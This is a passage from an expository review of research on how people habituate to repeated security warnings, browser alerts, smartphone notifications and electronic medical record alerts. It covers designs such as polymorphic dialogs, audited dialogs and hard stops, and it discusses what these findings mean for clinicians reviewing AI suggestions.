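In *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, 19 people chose options in a laboratory task and 18 answered notification dialogs on smartphones in everyday life. People became faster and more accurate as they formed a habit of choosing an option, which helps only until the right answer changes. In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tried to prevent the habit by changing the form of the required answer every time. The app store's warnings changed only in appearance, but with these dialogs a practised click could select the wrong answer.

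*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes warning dialogs in the email program Thunderbird. When a user clicked on a risky attachment, such as a Word file, the program warned her that it might contain a virus. She then had to choose whether she did not want to open the attachment, was curious about a suspicious message, or had reasons to expect the attachment. Follow-up questions asked, for example, whether the message mentioned a meeting she did not remember. If her answers did not justify the risk under the organisation's policy, the program explained why and blocked the file. The options appeared in random order, and the one that opened the file stayed inactive for a few seconds.

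Participants in the laboratory worked through one set of emails with Thunderbird's normal dialogs and then a similar set with the new ones. People who had been careless with the normal dialogs accepted significantly fewer unjustified risks with the new ones. They accepted about as many justified risks as before and took about as long to finish. Villamarín Salomón found no sign that the effect faded over up to eight unjustified risks. People accepted fewer unjustified risks once they had learned how much effort the dialogs required.

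However, the test provides little evidence about the effect of random order. The normal dialogs did not warn about viruses, while the new ones combined a warning, questions, explanations, a delay and shuffled options. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The finding about effort suggests that some people gave up on dubious attachments because opening them was a nuisance. Also, only participants who had done badly with the old dialogs went on to the new ones, and people selected for a bad result tend to do better the next time anyway. Because everyone used the old dialogs first, the design does not correct for this.

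The order of the options changed but their wording did not, so after a few attachments, a user could learn to look for the two sentences that would let her open a file. She first had to say that she had been expecting it, and then that none of the listed suspicions applied. Random order would keep her from clicking through without looking at the options, but she could still answer falsely.

### Answering to an auditor

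Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón designed audited dialogs to deal with false answers. Before opening the file, the program told the user that it would forward her answers to the organisation's auditors, who could suspend or fine her if they found them unjustifiable. A suspended user could open the auditors' notice but none of her other messages.

According to a later paper by Villamarín-Salomón and a co-author, auditing with penalties improved users' responses more than the polymorphic dialogs had. It is the only one of these designs aimed directly at users gaming the dialog. But only seven people rated the audited version in the thesis, far too few to estimate how large the benefit is or whether it lasts.

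The money experiment that Busse and colleagues ran alongside their replication is larger and points in the same direction. Its 1,236 participants were to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". In some groups, each correct acceptance earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to 50 cents, and anyone who accepted a message from "Unknown" lost the whole bonus. (All participants were eligible for the full amount afterwards.) The smaller bonus lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. No auditor was involved, so this is evidence about the effect of consequences, not of being watched. It suggests that many people who ignore a repeated dialog can still read it and will if a mistake costs them money.

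In the same experiment, people who did not have to swipe made wrong choices 16 percentage points more often if they had seen 20 dialogs before the first dangerous one than if they had seen one. The difference was about one point among people who had to swipe. This favours swiping, but dangerous messages were also much rarer in the 20-dialog group, so swiping may have reduced the errors caused by rarity rather than those caused by repetition.

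An audited user can also look for shortcuts. In Thunderbird, she could choose an option claiming that she had checked with the sender by phone, which an auditor reading her answers could not easily disprove. She could learn which answers the auditors accept, or discover that nobody reads them. How long auditing works therefore depends on how often the auditors catch someone, and their time costs money. Busse and colleagues consider the extra work unrealistic in many settings, although hospitals have tried something similar, letting colleagues read a doctor's reasons for overriding an alert.

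Rewards may be easier to sustain than penalties. In Villamarín-Salomón's later paper, people whom a program had rewarded for secure behaviour still behaved securely after several weeks without using it. This suggests that they remembered the behaviour, but habituated responses also recover during a break, so the result does not show how people would behave after several weeks of daily prompts and rewards.

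### Minutes of practice

The tests of swiping and typing all lasted only minutes. The longest period of repetition before the message changed was about two and a half minutes, and participants in the money experiment took six minutes on average. A typical participant who swiped had seen 17 to 20 dialogs, about as many as the clinician would see in half a day.

One dialog a second leaves no time for recovery, so the ordinary dialog may stay effective longer at work than it did in these experiments. But the experiments may overstate how long the swipe stays effective. The participants did nothing except answer dialogs and had no reason to expect another session the next day, so they had less reason than the clinician to look for a way around the swipe.

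## Browser warnings in everyday use and the influence of routine notifications

Browser records from 2013 contradict the impression, left by experiments with repeated dialogs, that people ignore nearly every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The browsers automatically reported this data for users who shared usage statistics with Mozilla or Google.

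The study covered malware, phishing and SSL warnings, all of which filled the whole page and discouraged users from continuing but still let them proceed. Malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. Both an attacker intercepting the connection and a badly configured server can trigger an SSL warning, and the browser usually cannot distinguish between them.

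| Warning | Proceeded in Firefox | Clicks needed | Proceeded in Chrome | Clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| SSL | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

For five of the six warnings, most people did not continue to the site. The Firefox SSL figure is the least certain, because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version.

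In earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants proceeded past a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes in the warning's wording may explain some of the gap between these figures and those from everyday use, but laboratory studies probably exaggerate how many people ignore a warning. Their comparisons between warning designs are more reliable than their absolute percentages.

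### What the differences imply about design

Extra clicks seem to have deterred few people. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning and still did so more often than Firefox users, who had to click once. Of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's SSL warning, 85% completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that another click is unlikely to change their minds. The users of the two browsers may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The results fit the distinction between friction and forcing, since a second click adds effort but nothing to think about.

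The gap between the two SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox's page showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title. When Chrome later tried a copy of Firefox's page, the share of its users who proceeded fell from 68% to 56%, so appearance mattered but explained only part of the gap. Chrome also did not let users proceed past the error on certain important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

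Firefox also stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one override in two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%), even though the person behaved the same way in both browsers. A hospital that compares override rates between two systems could likewise mistake a difference in recording for a difference in behaviour if only one system stores past answers.

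### Repetition or false alarms

Chrome's SSL warning included the type of error. The most common error, a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not recognise, accounted for 56% of warnings, and people proceeded past 82% of these. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of warnings, and people proceeded past 57% of them. People also dismissed warnings about the most common error fastest. About half of those who proceeded did so within 1.7 seconds for an unrecognised issuer and within 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

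Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, their term for inattention caused by too many warnings. But the errors also differed in how surprising they were. A site whose certificate has an unrecognised issuer produces the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired-certificate warning often appears on a site that worked the day before.

The counts also suggest that the typical user didn't see enough SSL warnings to become habituated to them. In about five weeks, Chrome recorded 16.7 million SSL warnings on 4.5 million browsers, or 3.7 for each browser that showed any. The students in the app store experiment saw more than that in a day. The averages for malware and phishing warnings were 2.8 and 1.9, so frequency alone doesn't explain well why people ignored SSL warnings so much more often. Some people may have seen the same warning repeatedly on a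 favourite site, which the averages would hide. Still, learned distrust seems a better explanation, because SSL warnings were often false alarms. An earlier study that Akhawe and Felt cite found that configuration errors caused false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites.

Data on Chrome's malware warning also hint that people are more likely to ignore a warning they do not believe. The share of people who proceeded past it varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, although its design stayed the same. In Firefox, the rate stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average. Akhawe and Felt explain the difference by how the browsers handled a page with an advertisement from a dangerous address. Chrome blocked the whole page, and users who trusted the site did not believe the warning. Firefox silently blocked only the advertisement. They did not test this explanation,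 but if it is right, doubt about a warning can double the rate at which people ignore it, even if they see it no more often.

### The reasons people gave

Google changed Chrome's SSL warning after 2013. In a test of a design that visually promoted the safe choice, the share of people who turned back rose from 31% to 58%, though many still did not understand the warning. This is a success for a browser because turning back is nearly always safe. A clinician reviewing an AI's suggestions has no such default, because most of the suggestions are right and a design that nudged her to reject them all would do harm.

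In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning why they had or had not followed it. The users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and neither habituation nor any other single failure dominated. Reeder and colleagues conclude that further progress will require correcting a range of smaller misunderstandings.

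This is good evidence against the idea that users click through every warning without thinking. It is weaker evidence about habituation, because people may not notice that they are paying less attention. Someone who dismisses a warning after one second can still give a sensible reason for it in a survey.

Browsers have changed their warnings and their rules for remembering decisions since these two studies, so the percentages may not describe what people do today. Public figures on the scale of the 2013 count are hard to find for current versions. More recently, researchers have studied whether people can habituate to a warning they have never seen.

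### Carry-over from routine notifications

Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines that keep dialogs consistent across programs, which encourages the kind of resemblance that lets habituation generalize. The 2019 conference paper *The Fog of Warnings* cites data from 40,191 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. If habituation to these notifications carries over to security warnings, users may respond less strongly to a warning even the first time it appears.

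In the 2019 paper's experiment, 600 people recruited on Amazon's job marketplace did a task that took about five minutes. They were shown web pages containing pictures of Batman and had ten seconds to classify each picture as animated or photographic. After each answer, a notification showed their performance, and they had to click "continue". The notification was styled like Firefox's request for permission to use a person's location.

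Each person saw one security message, and the task ended there. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notification had appeared, and half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notifications. The message was one of four copies of real Firefox dialogs. The location request looked most like the notifications, followed by a request to install an add-on. The other two looked quite different. One offered to save a program, and the other offered to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs that can carry malware). A fifth group saw a picture of a yellow duck. Each combination of message and position had about 60 people.

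The results in the table are calculated from the paper's statistical models. Mouse speed is in pixels per millisecond, and the paper treats faster movement as a sign of less attention.

| Message | Proceeded, no notifications before | Proceeded, after 14 notifications | Change in response time | Change in mouse speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | −1.1 s | +0.10 |
| Add-on request | 25% | 39% | −0.7 s | +0.11 |
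| Save a program | 3% | 3% | −0.5 s | +0.32 |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | +0.1 s | +0.18 |
| Yellow duck | – | – | −0.2 s | −0.10 |

Seeing fourteen harmless notifications, just over half the number an Android user receives on an average day, nearly doubled the share of people who gave a website their location. This increase is statistically significant (two-sided p of about .015). The increase in people who accepted the add-on request is less certain, because its reported p-value of .047 is one-sided and corresponds to about .09 on a two-sided test. People began to dismiss the notifications quickly after about four.

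### Ruling out fatigue

The duck was there to rule out fatigue, like the new pictures in the five-day study. Neither response time nor mouse speed changed significantly for the duck. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a general increase in mouse speed as large as the average for the four security messages, or a general drop in response time as large as the one for the location request.

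The duck has limits as a control. It posed no risk, so it can't show whether fatigue affects the decision to proceed. A duck in the middle of a Batman task might also get the attention of someone too tired to read a normal dialog. Ruling out fatigue still leaves other explanations, and *The Fog of Warnings* mentions that participants may have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Participants who had practised clicking "continue" on one kind of box could have repeated the movement on a similar one, which would be learned click-through and not habituation.

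### How much similarity matters

The paper concludes that carry-over is stronger when a warning looks more like the notifications. The decisions support this only moderately. When the reported estimates for the two similar messages are combined and compared with those for the two dissimilar ones, the difference has a two-sided p of about .04. The response times also roughly follow the order of similarity. The paper describes the change for the "save a program" message as no different from zero, but its table gives a p-value of .021, so there may have been some carry-over even to a dialog that looked quite different.

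Mouse speed showed the opposite pattern, rising most for the two messages that looked least like the notifications and least for the two that looked most like them. *The Fog of Warnings* nevertheless presents the mouse data as evidence that similarity matters. Either mouse speed is a poor measure of attention when dialogs have different layouts, or similarity matters less than the paper claims.

The messages also differed in content. Almost nobody agreed to save an unknown program, whether or not they had seen notifications first, perhaps because an unexpected download is suspicious no matter how the dialog looks. A cleaner test would use the same message in two visual designs.

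The 2025 journal article *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans, in which habituation to notifications carried over to warnings. Making a warning look different from the notifications reduced the carry-over. So did requiring a different action to respond to it, a possibility the 2019 paper had left to future research. A swipe is one example, provided that people do not also swipe away their everyday notifications.

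The article also argues that carry-over is unconscious and can affect people who know that a warning is not a notification. Consistent with this, people surveyed in the 2019 experiment reported more concern about most of the security messages than about the notifications, even after dismissing 14 notifications. If the argument is right, teaching staff to recognise an important dialog won't be enough to keep them paying attention to it. Both papers come from the group that ran the five-day and three-week experiments, so an independent replication would make the case considerably stronger.

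### A forcing step on its first showing

Suppose the hospital follows the advice to use forcing sparingly. It replaces the 40 daily confirmations with a step that appears only about once a week, when a suggestion looks dangerous, and asks the clinician to stop and think. Seeing the step this rarely should cause little habituation by itself, but she may treat it as a routine box from the first time it appears. The hospital's programmers build it from the same components as the boxes that ask her to save a note, close a record or confirm a printer, and she dismisses dozens of those every day.

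Without earlier notifications, 75% of people refused the location request, and after 14 notifications, 54% did. A hospital that first measured its forcing step after a similar drop might conclude that the step had never worked very well, when other dialogs had weakened it before launch. A study of fading would then start from a baseline that was too low. To detect this, the hospital could give half of the staff the step in the usual style and the other half a version with a distinctive look, starting on the first day. If the distinctive version worked better at the first showing, that would suggest carry-over from other dialogs, although a more striking design might also work better without any carry-over.

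A distinctive design for the forcing step works only while other messages look different. If the hospital's pharmacy, billing and scheduling programs all adopt the same red panel for their own messages, the clinician will soon see it every hour. Someone therefore has to reserve the design for the forcing step. Removing routine notifications would also help.

### Why some warnings keep working

The browser records and the notification experiment are compatible. Most people heeded malware warnings in 2013, which were rare, filled the page unlike ordinary dialogs, and were nearly always correct. The location request was just as new to participants in the Batman task, but it looked like something they had been dismissing for several minutes, and they became much more likely to accept it. More than half still refused, so carry-over weakened their response but did not eliminate it.

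Chrome's SSL warning shows that a rare and distinctive warning can still fail. Chrome users saw it only slightly more often than the malware warning, and both warnings took up the whole page, but users proceeded past the SSL warning three times as often. The most obvious remaining difference is that the SSL warning was often wrong.

Accuracy is also the hardest of these properties for the hospital to copy. Browser makers had a list of dangerous sites, but the hospital has no list of the AI's wrong suggestions. If it had one, it could correct them without asking the clinician. If the AI is wrong in 4 cases out of 40 and the weekly forcing step appears at random, the step will accompany a correct suggestion nine times out of ten. To do better, the hospital will have to rely on an imperfect sign of error, such as low confidence from the AI or a conflict with the patient's other drugs, and each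 false alarm will give the clinician a reason to take the next alarm less seriously.

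## Repeated alerts in electronic medical records

Clinicians have worked with frequent false alarms for years. An electronic medical record compares what a clinician enters with a set of rules and shows an alert when a rule applies. Drug alerts appear while she writes an order. If she prescribes a painkiller for a patient who takes a blood thinner, a box may open to warn her about bleeding, and she can cancel the order or go ahead. Reminders, such as one that a flu vaccine is due, usually appear when she opens a patient's record. Some alerts are interruptive, meaning she has to respond before she can continue. Others appear in a side panel, and she can ignore them without a click.

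The override rate is the share of the alerts clinicians receive that they override. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a range of 49% to 96%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) gives almost the same range for rule-based alerts. These rates depend on what counts as accepting an alert. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it recommended. A clinician who closed the reminder and ordered the recommended vaccine from another screen would have counted as overriding it.

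### Why a high override rate can be correct

If 5 of every 100 alerts matter, a clinician who reads every alert and judges perfectly will accept those 5 and override the other 95, so her override rate is 95%. Less careful clinicians can have a similar rate.

| How the clinician works | Important alerts accepted, of 5 | Other alerts accepted, of 95 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert and judges perfectly | 5 | 0 | 95% |
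| Reads a random half, dismisses the rest unread | 2.5 on average | 0 | 97.5% |
| Accepts 5 alerts at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average | 95% |
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If a share π of the alerts matters, and a clinician accepts a share s of those and a share f of the rest, her override rate is 1 − πs − (1 − π)f. With π at 0.05 and f at zero, accepting every important alert rather than none lowers the rate by only five percentage points. If a hospital's clinicians went from accepting all the important alerts to accepting half of them, the override rate would rise only from 95% to 97.5%.

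Clinicians often have a reason for overriding an alert. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the reasons available to clinicians were commitments to a later action, such as a monitoring test, or statements that the alert was inaccurate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 60% of the time. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, discuss it with the patient or review the chart. Some of them surely picked the quickest option on the list, but we can't tell how many from the override rate.

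Sometimes the alert is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that tells physicians to verify a patient's home medications. It fires if they start before the pharmacist has finished her part, so they are right to override it.

The response rate per alert can fall even when clinicians respond just as often for each patient. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (2020), a redesign raised the number of times an alert fired from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so the response rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%.

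### Data that would separate judgment from inattention

The worst problem with override rates is that they don't show which alerts deserved action. If independent clinicians review a sample of charts and mark the alerts that did, a hospital can calculate how many of those its staff accepted. Few hospitals do this. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides or acceptances were appropriate. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues propose measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. They have not yet tested this measure, but it would take into account whether each response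 was appropriate.

Where chart review is too expensive, other records can help show whether clinicians are reading the alerts. If a clinician promises to repeat a blood pressure measurement, the record will show whether they did. Very short reading times can rule out careful thought. If clinicians are reading the alerts, they should also respond more often when the danger to the patient is greater.

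A hospital can get a baseline by running an alert silently, so that the software records when the alert would have fired but shows clinicians nothing. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) used this method for an alert about sinus infections. While the alert was silent, 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment, compared with 30% once clinicians could see it. Other care for the same infection, which served as a check on general improvement, did not change significantly. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, compared with about one second for the practised dialogs in the status-line experiments. This before-and-after comparison lacked random assignment, but it is much better evidence of the alert's value than an override rate would be.

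### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first, cognitive overload, is that clinicians receive too much information and have too little time to pick out what is useful. Uninformative alerts add to the overload and teach clinicians that alerts are unreliable, so this explanation includes learned distrust. The second is desensitization from repeated exposure to the same alert, which is close to habituation.

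The data cover 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The median clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, and got nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The study defined a repeat as the same alert for the same patient and clinician within a year. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats. The model predicts that acceptance would be about a third lower for a clinician at the upper quartile for repeated reminders (35.1%) than for one at the lower quartile (16.5%).

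The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against fatigue in the strict sense, because annual totals are too crude to show when a clinician was busiest.

These figures don't establish that repetition made clinicians accept fewer reminders. If a reminder comes back at every visit until someone acts on it, ignoring reminders produces both more repeats and more reminders per visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more of both, even if repetition had no effect on them. The study compared averages for each clinician, so it can't rule out this explanation.

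Many repeats were also probably pointless. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its later showings for the same patient, and those who had first accepted it still overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Someone who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to change that decision at each renewal. Firefox avoided this kind of repetition by storing the user's decision.

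Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. If desensitization occurred, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

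Ancker and colleagues conclude that desensitization had no support. Their conclusion holds for a slow decline in response over many months, but it is weaker evidence against habituation in general, because the six reminders joined thousands of others that looked much the same. If habituation carries over between similar messages, as it seemed to do between notifications and Firefox dialogs, the response to a new reminder may start out weak and have little room to decline further. Monthly averages could also hide a rapid decline in the first few days.

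### A recruitment alert over 36 weeks

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. The study followed 178 physicians whose software alerted them when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. According to *Study*, a Health Data Management news report on the research, physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first and 35% in the 36th week. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks and then stabilised.

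The 2.7% is a relative decline, so each period's rate is 0.973 times the previous one. After the 17 steps from the first period to the last, the rate would be 50% × 0.973¹⁷, or about 31%. The observed 35% is a little higher, which fits the report that the decline levelled off. A decline of 2.7% per week, as Ancker and colleagues cite it, would have left the rate at only about 19%.

This decline is very slow in calendar time. At 2.7% every two weeks, the response rate would take about a year to halve, while students' odds of refusing a risky app in the app store halved in less than six days. But the decline was faster per alert. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907 alerts, or about five per physician. The odds of a response therefore fell by nearly half over roughly five alerts, while halving the odds in the app store took 26 static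 warnings. Some physicians must have received many more than five alerts, but most had weeks to recover between them. Repetition of this one alert is therefore not a convincing explanation for the whole decline.

Referrals fell faster than responses, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of all alerts, about two thirds of responses led to a referral at the start and a quarter at the end. Physicians may have run out of suitable patients, or learned that the trial turned down most of the patients they referred. Or they may have gamed the alert by continuing to respond but choosing whichever option closed it soonest. Embi and Leonard's response rate alone would have overstated how well the alert was working.

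### The influence of other alerts

In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed a single alert for 41 months at the University of California, Los Angeles. The alert appeared in a side panel when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. The study counted a response if the physician added a diagnosis, opened a guideline or stated what they had done. It covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits.

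The response rate stayed between 50% and 60% until June 2019, when the average number of other reminders shown during the same visit rose from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months. After adjustment for differences between physicians and patients, the chance of a response varied with how many reminders of any kind the physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

| Reminders seen in the past 90 days | Chance of a response |
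|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The number of competing reminders on the screen mattered much less. The chance of a response was 35% with none and 30% with three or more.

The median physician saw the depression alert only 72 times in the whole period, less than twice a month, so its own repetition can hardly explain why physicians responded to it less. The other reminders seem to have caused the decline, either because habituation carried over from them or because physicians learned from them that reminders were seldom useful. The decline was gradual, which suggests something learned. If physicians had only been overwhelmed by a crowded screen, their responses should have dropped as soon as the new reminders arrived.

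The pattern also held when Murad and colleagues compared each physician only with herself, but their model did not adjust for the date or for the number of patients a physician saw. Busy physicians see more reminders, and much else changed after June 2019, including a software upgrade and the pandemic. Some of the difference between 39% and 20% may therefore have other causes.

Physicians still paid some attention. Each extra point on the depression questionnaire raised the odds of a response by 5%, so the odds were about 60% higher for a patient who scored 20 than for one who scored 10. Either physicians were reading the score, which appeared at the top of the alert, or they already knew which patients were most unwell.

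### Learned distrust

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 Australian hospital doctors, some of whom described a settled opinion about alerts. One said of the alerts in the hospital's system that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Others quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. These doctors could explain why they ignored alerts, whereas people can become habituated to alerts without having a reason to ignore them.

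Ancker and colleagues point to probability matching, a related finding from other kinds of alarm. People adjust how often they respond to match how often responding is useful. If 5% of alerts matter, they may end up responding to about 5%. This protects patients only if those are the alerts that matter. The third clinician in the table above matches the probability perfectly and still misses nearly every important alert.

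Clinicians' distrust of alerts can also become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones.

If distrust is a major cause of fading, prescribers should keep responding for years to an alert that is usually worth reading. They did so with a drug-gene alert, which warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that prescribers accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020, between 62% and 66% in the next three years, and 60% in 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but the study's counts imply that they accepted 96% when the patient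 had not. Prescribers seem to have judged, often reasonably, that someone who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk.

The alert was specific, but it was also rare, firing only 2,361 times in five years, and either trait could explain the steady response rate. New prescribers may also have replaced some of those who had stopped responding.

### Whether removing alerts restores attention

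Hospitals can remove the least useful alerts in the hope that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a pediatric hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but the rate could have fallen just as much if they treated the remaining alerts as before. They had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden, they would be accepting 7 of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%.

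A proper test of whether removing less important alerts makes clinicians heed the important ones compares responses to the same important alerts before and after the removal. In at least one health system, switching off the least serious drug-interaction alerts raised acceptance of the most serious ones by a few percentage points, though clinicians still overrode most of these serious alerts. This suggests a small, incomplete recovery, which is what one would expect at first if clinicians had been overriding alerts because they distrusted them.

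*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger removal at a Japanese university hospital, which dropped two alerts that had interrupted physicians about 13,000 times a month. One identified a drug as powerful. The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which lowers the hospital's reimbursement. In the paper's survey, 55% of physicians said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, though only a quarter of the staff replied.

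Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not jump afterwards. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so even an alert that physicians particularly disliked may have led a few of them to prescribe fewer drugs. Takizawa and colleagues did not measure responses to the remaining alerts, so their study does not show whether physicians' attention recovered.

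Many hospitals may never find out whether their alerts lose effect with repeated use. According to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the information systems staff interviewed considered an alert successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. Their definition did not include acceptance or patient outcomes, and the hospital seldom changed or retired an alert.

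### Alerts filtered by AI

Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts without removing whole categories. MedGuard, the system tested in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, flags prescriptions that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and clinicians accepted 57% of them, far above the usual rate for rule-based drug alerts. However, in some of these cases clinicians only added a missing diagnosis to the record and did not change the treatment. The study also had no comparison group, and an overall acceptance rate does not show whether clinicians accepted fewer alerts over time.

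In *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), a collection of case studies, a hospital in Israel reports that an AI system called MedAware issued close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure is a rate per alert, the new system led to fewer changes in total, because the cut in alerts was much larger than the rise in the rate. Whether patients were safer would then depend on how many of the lost changes would have mattered.

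Some proposed filters learn from each prescriber's past responses and hide the kinds of alert she tends to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists this among approaches for which studies have so far shown only feasibility at single sites. If a clinician overrides important alerts because she has stopped reading them, the filter will learn to hide them, and her override rate will fall. A filter trained on independent judgments of which alerts mattered would avoid this problem, but it would need chart reviews that hospitals rarely pay for. Many hospitals have instead taken the cheaper option of making selected alerts harder to dismiss, by blocking the order or requiring a reason.

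## Hard stops and required reasons in medical records

A hard stop blocks an order until the prescriber meets a condition, so they cannot dismiss it out of habit. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a hard stop, which their team at the University of Pennsylvania had published in 2010. The alert covered the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it.

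The team randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the alert or to the phone calls alone. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited" except when a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. It was a "nearly" hard stop because prescribers who didn't want to give up one of the drugs could phone the pharmacy or type that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. The warning text mentioned only the phone call.

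After 111 of the 194 alerts (57%), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and the same was true of only 20 of them (13.5%). Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made reordering 88% less likely, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians repeated 43% of orders with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of half.

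The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed when the trial ended. Only 55 clinicians set off the alert, about 3.5 times each, so they can hardly have become used to it from seeing it repeatedly. Residents may have told one another how to get around it, or they may already have learned from other alerts to pay little attention. The trial also began in August, soon after new residents start work in American hospitals, and they may have become more willing to insist on their orders as the year went on.

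The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed. Two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. A third waited three days for the antibiotic, and the fourth, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. They made up 8% of the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding it from the control group.

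Nobody counted the bleeds that the alert prevented, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and it highlights this trial because of the delays. The alert could be both effective and dangerous because clinicians often followed it, even in some cases where it was wrong.

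### What clinicians enter as a reason

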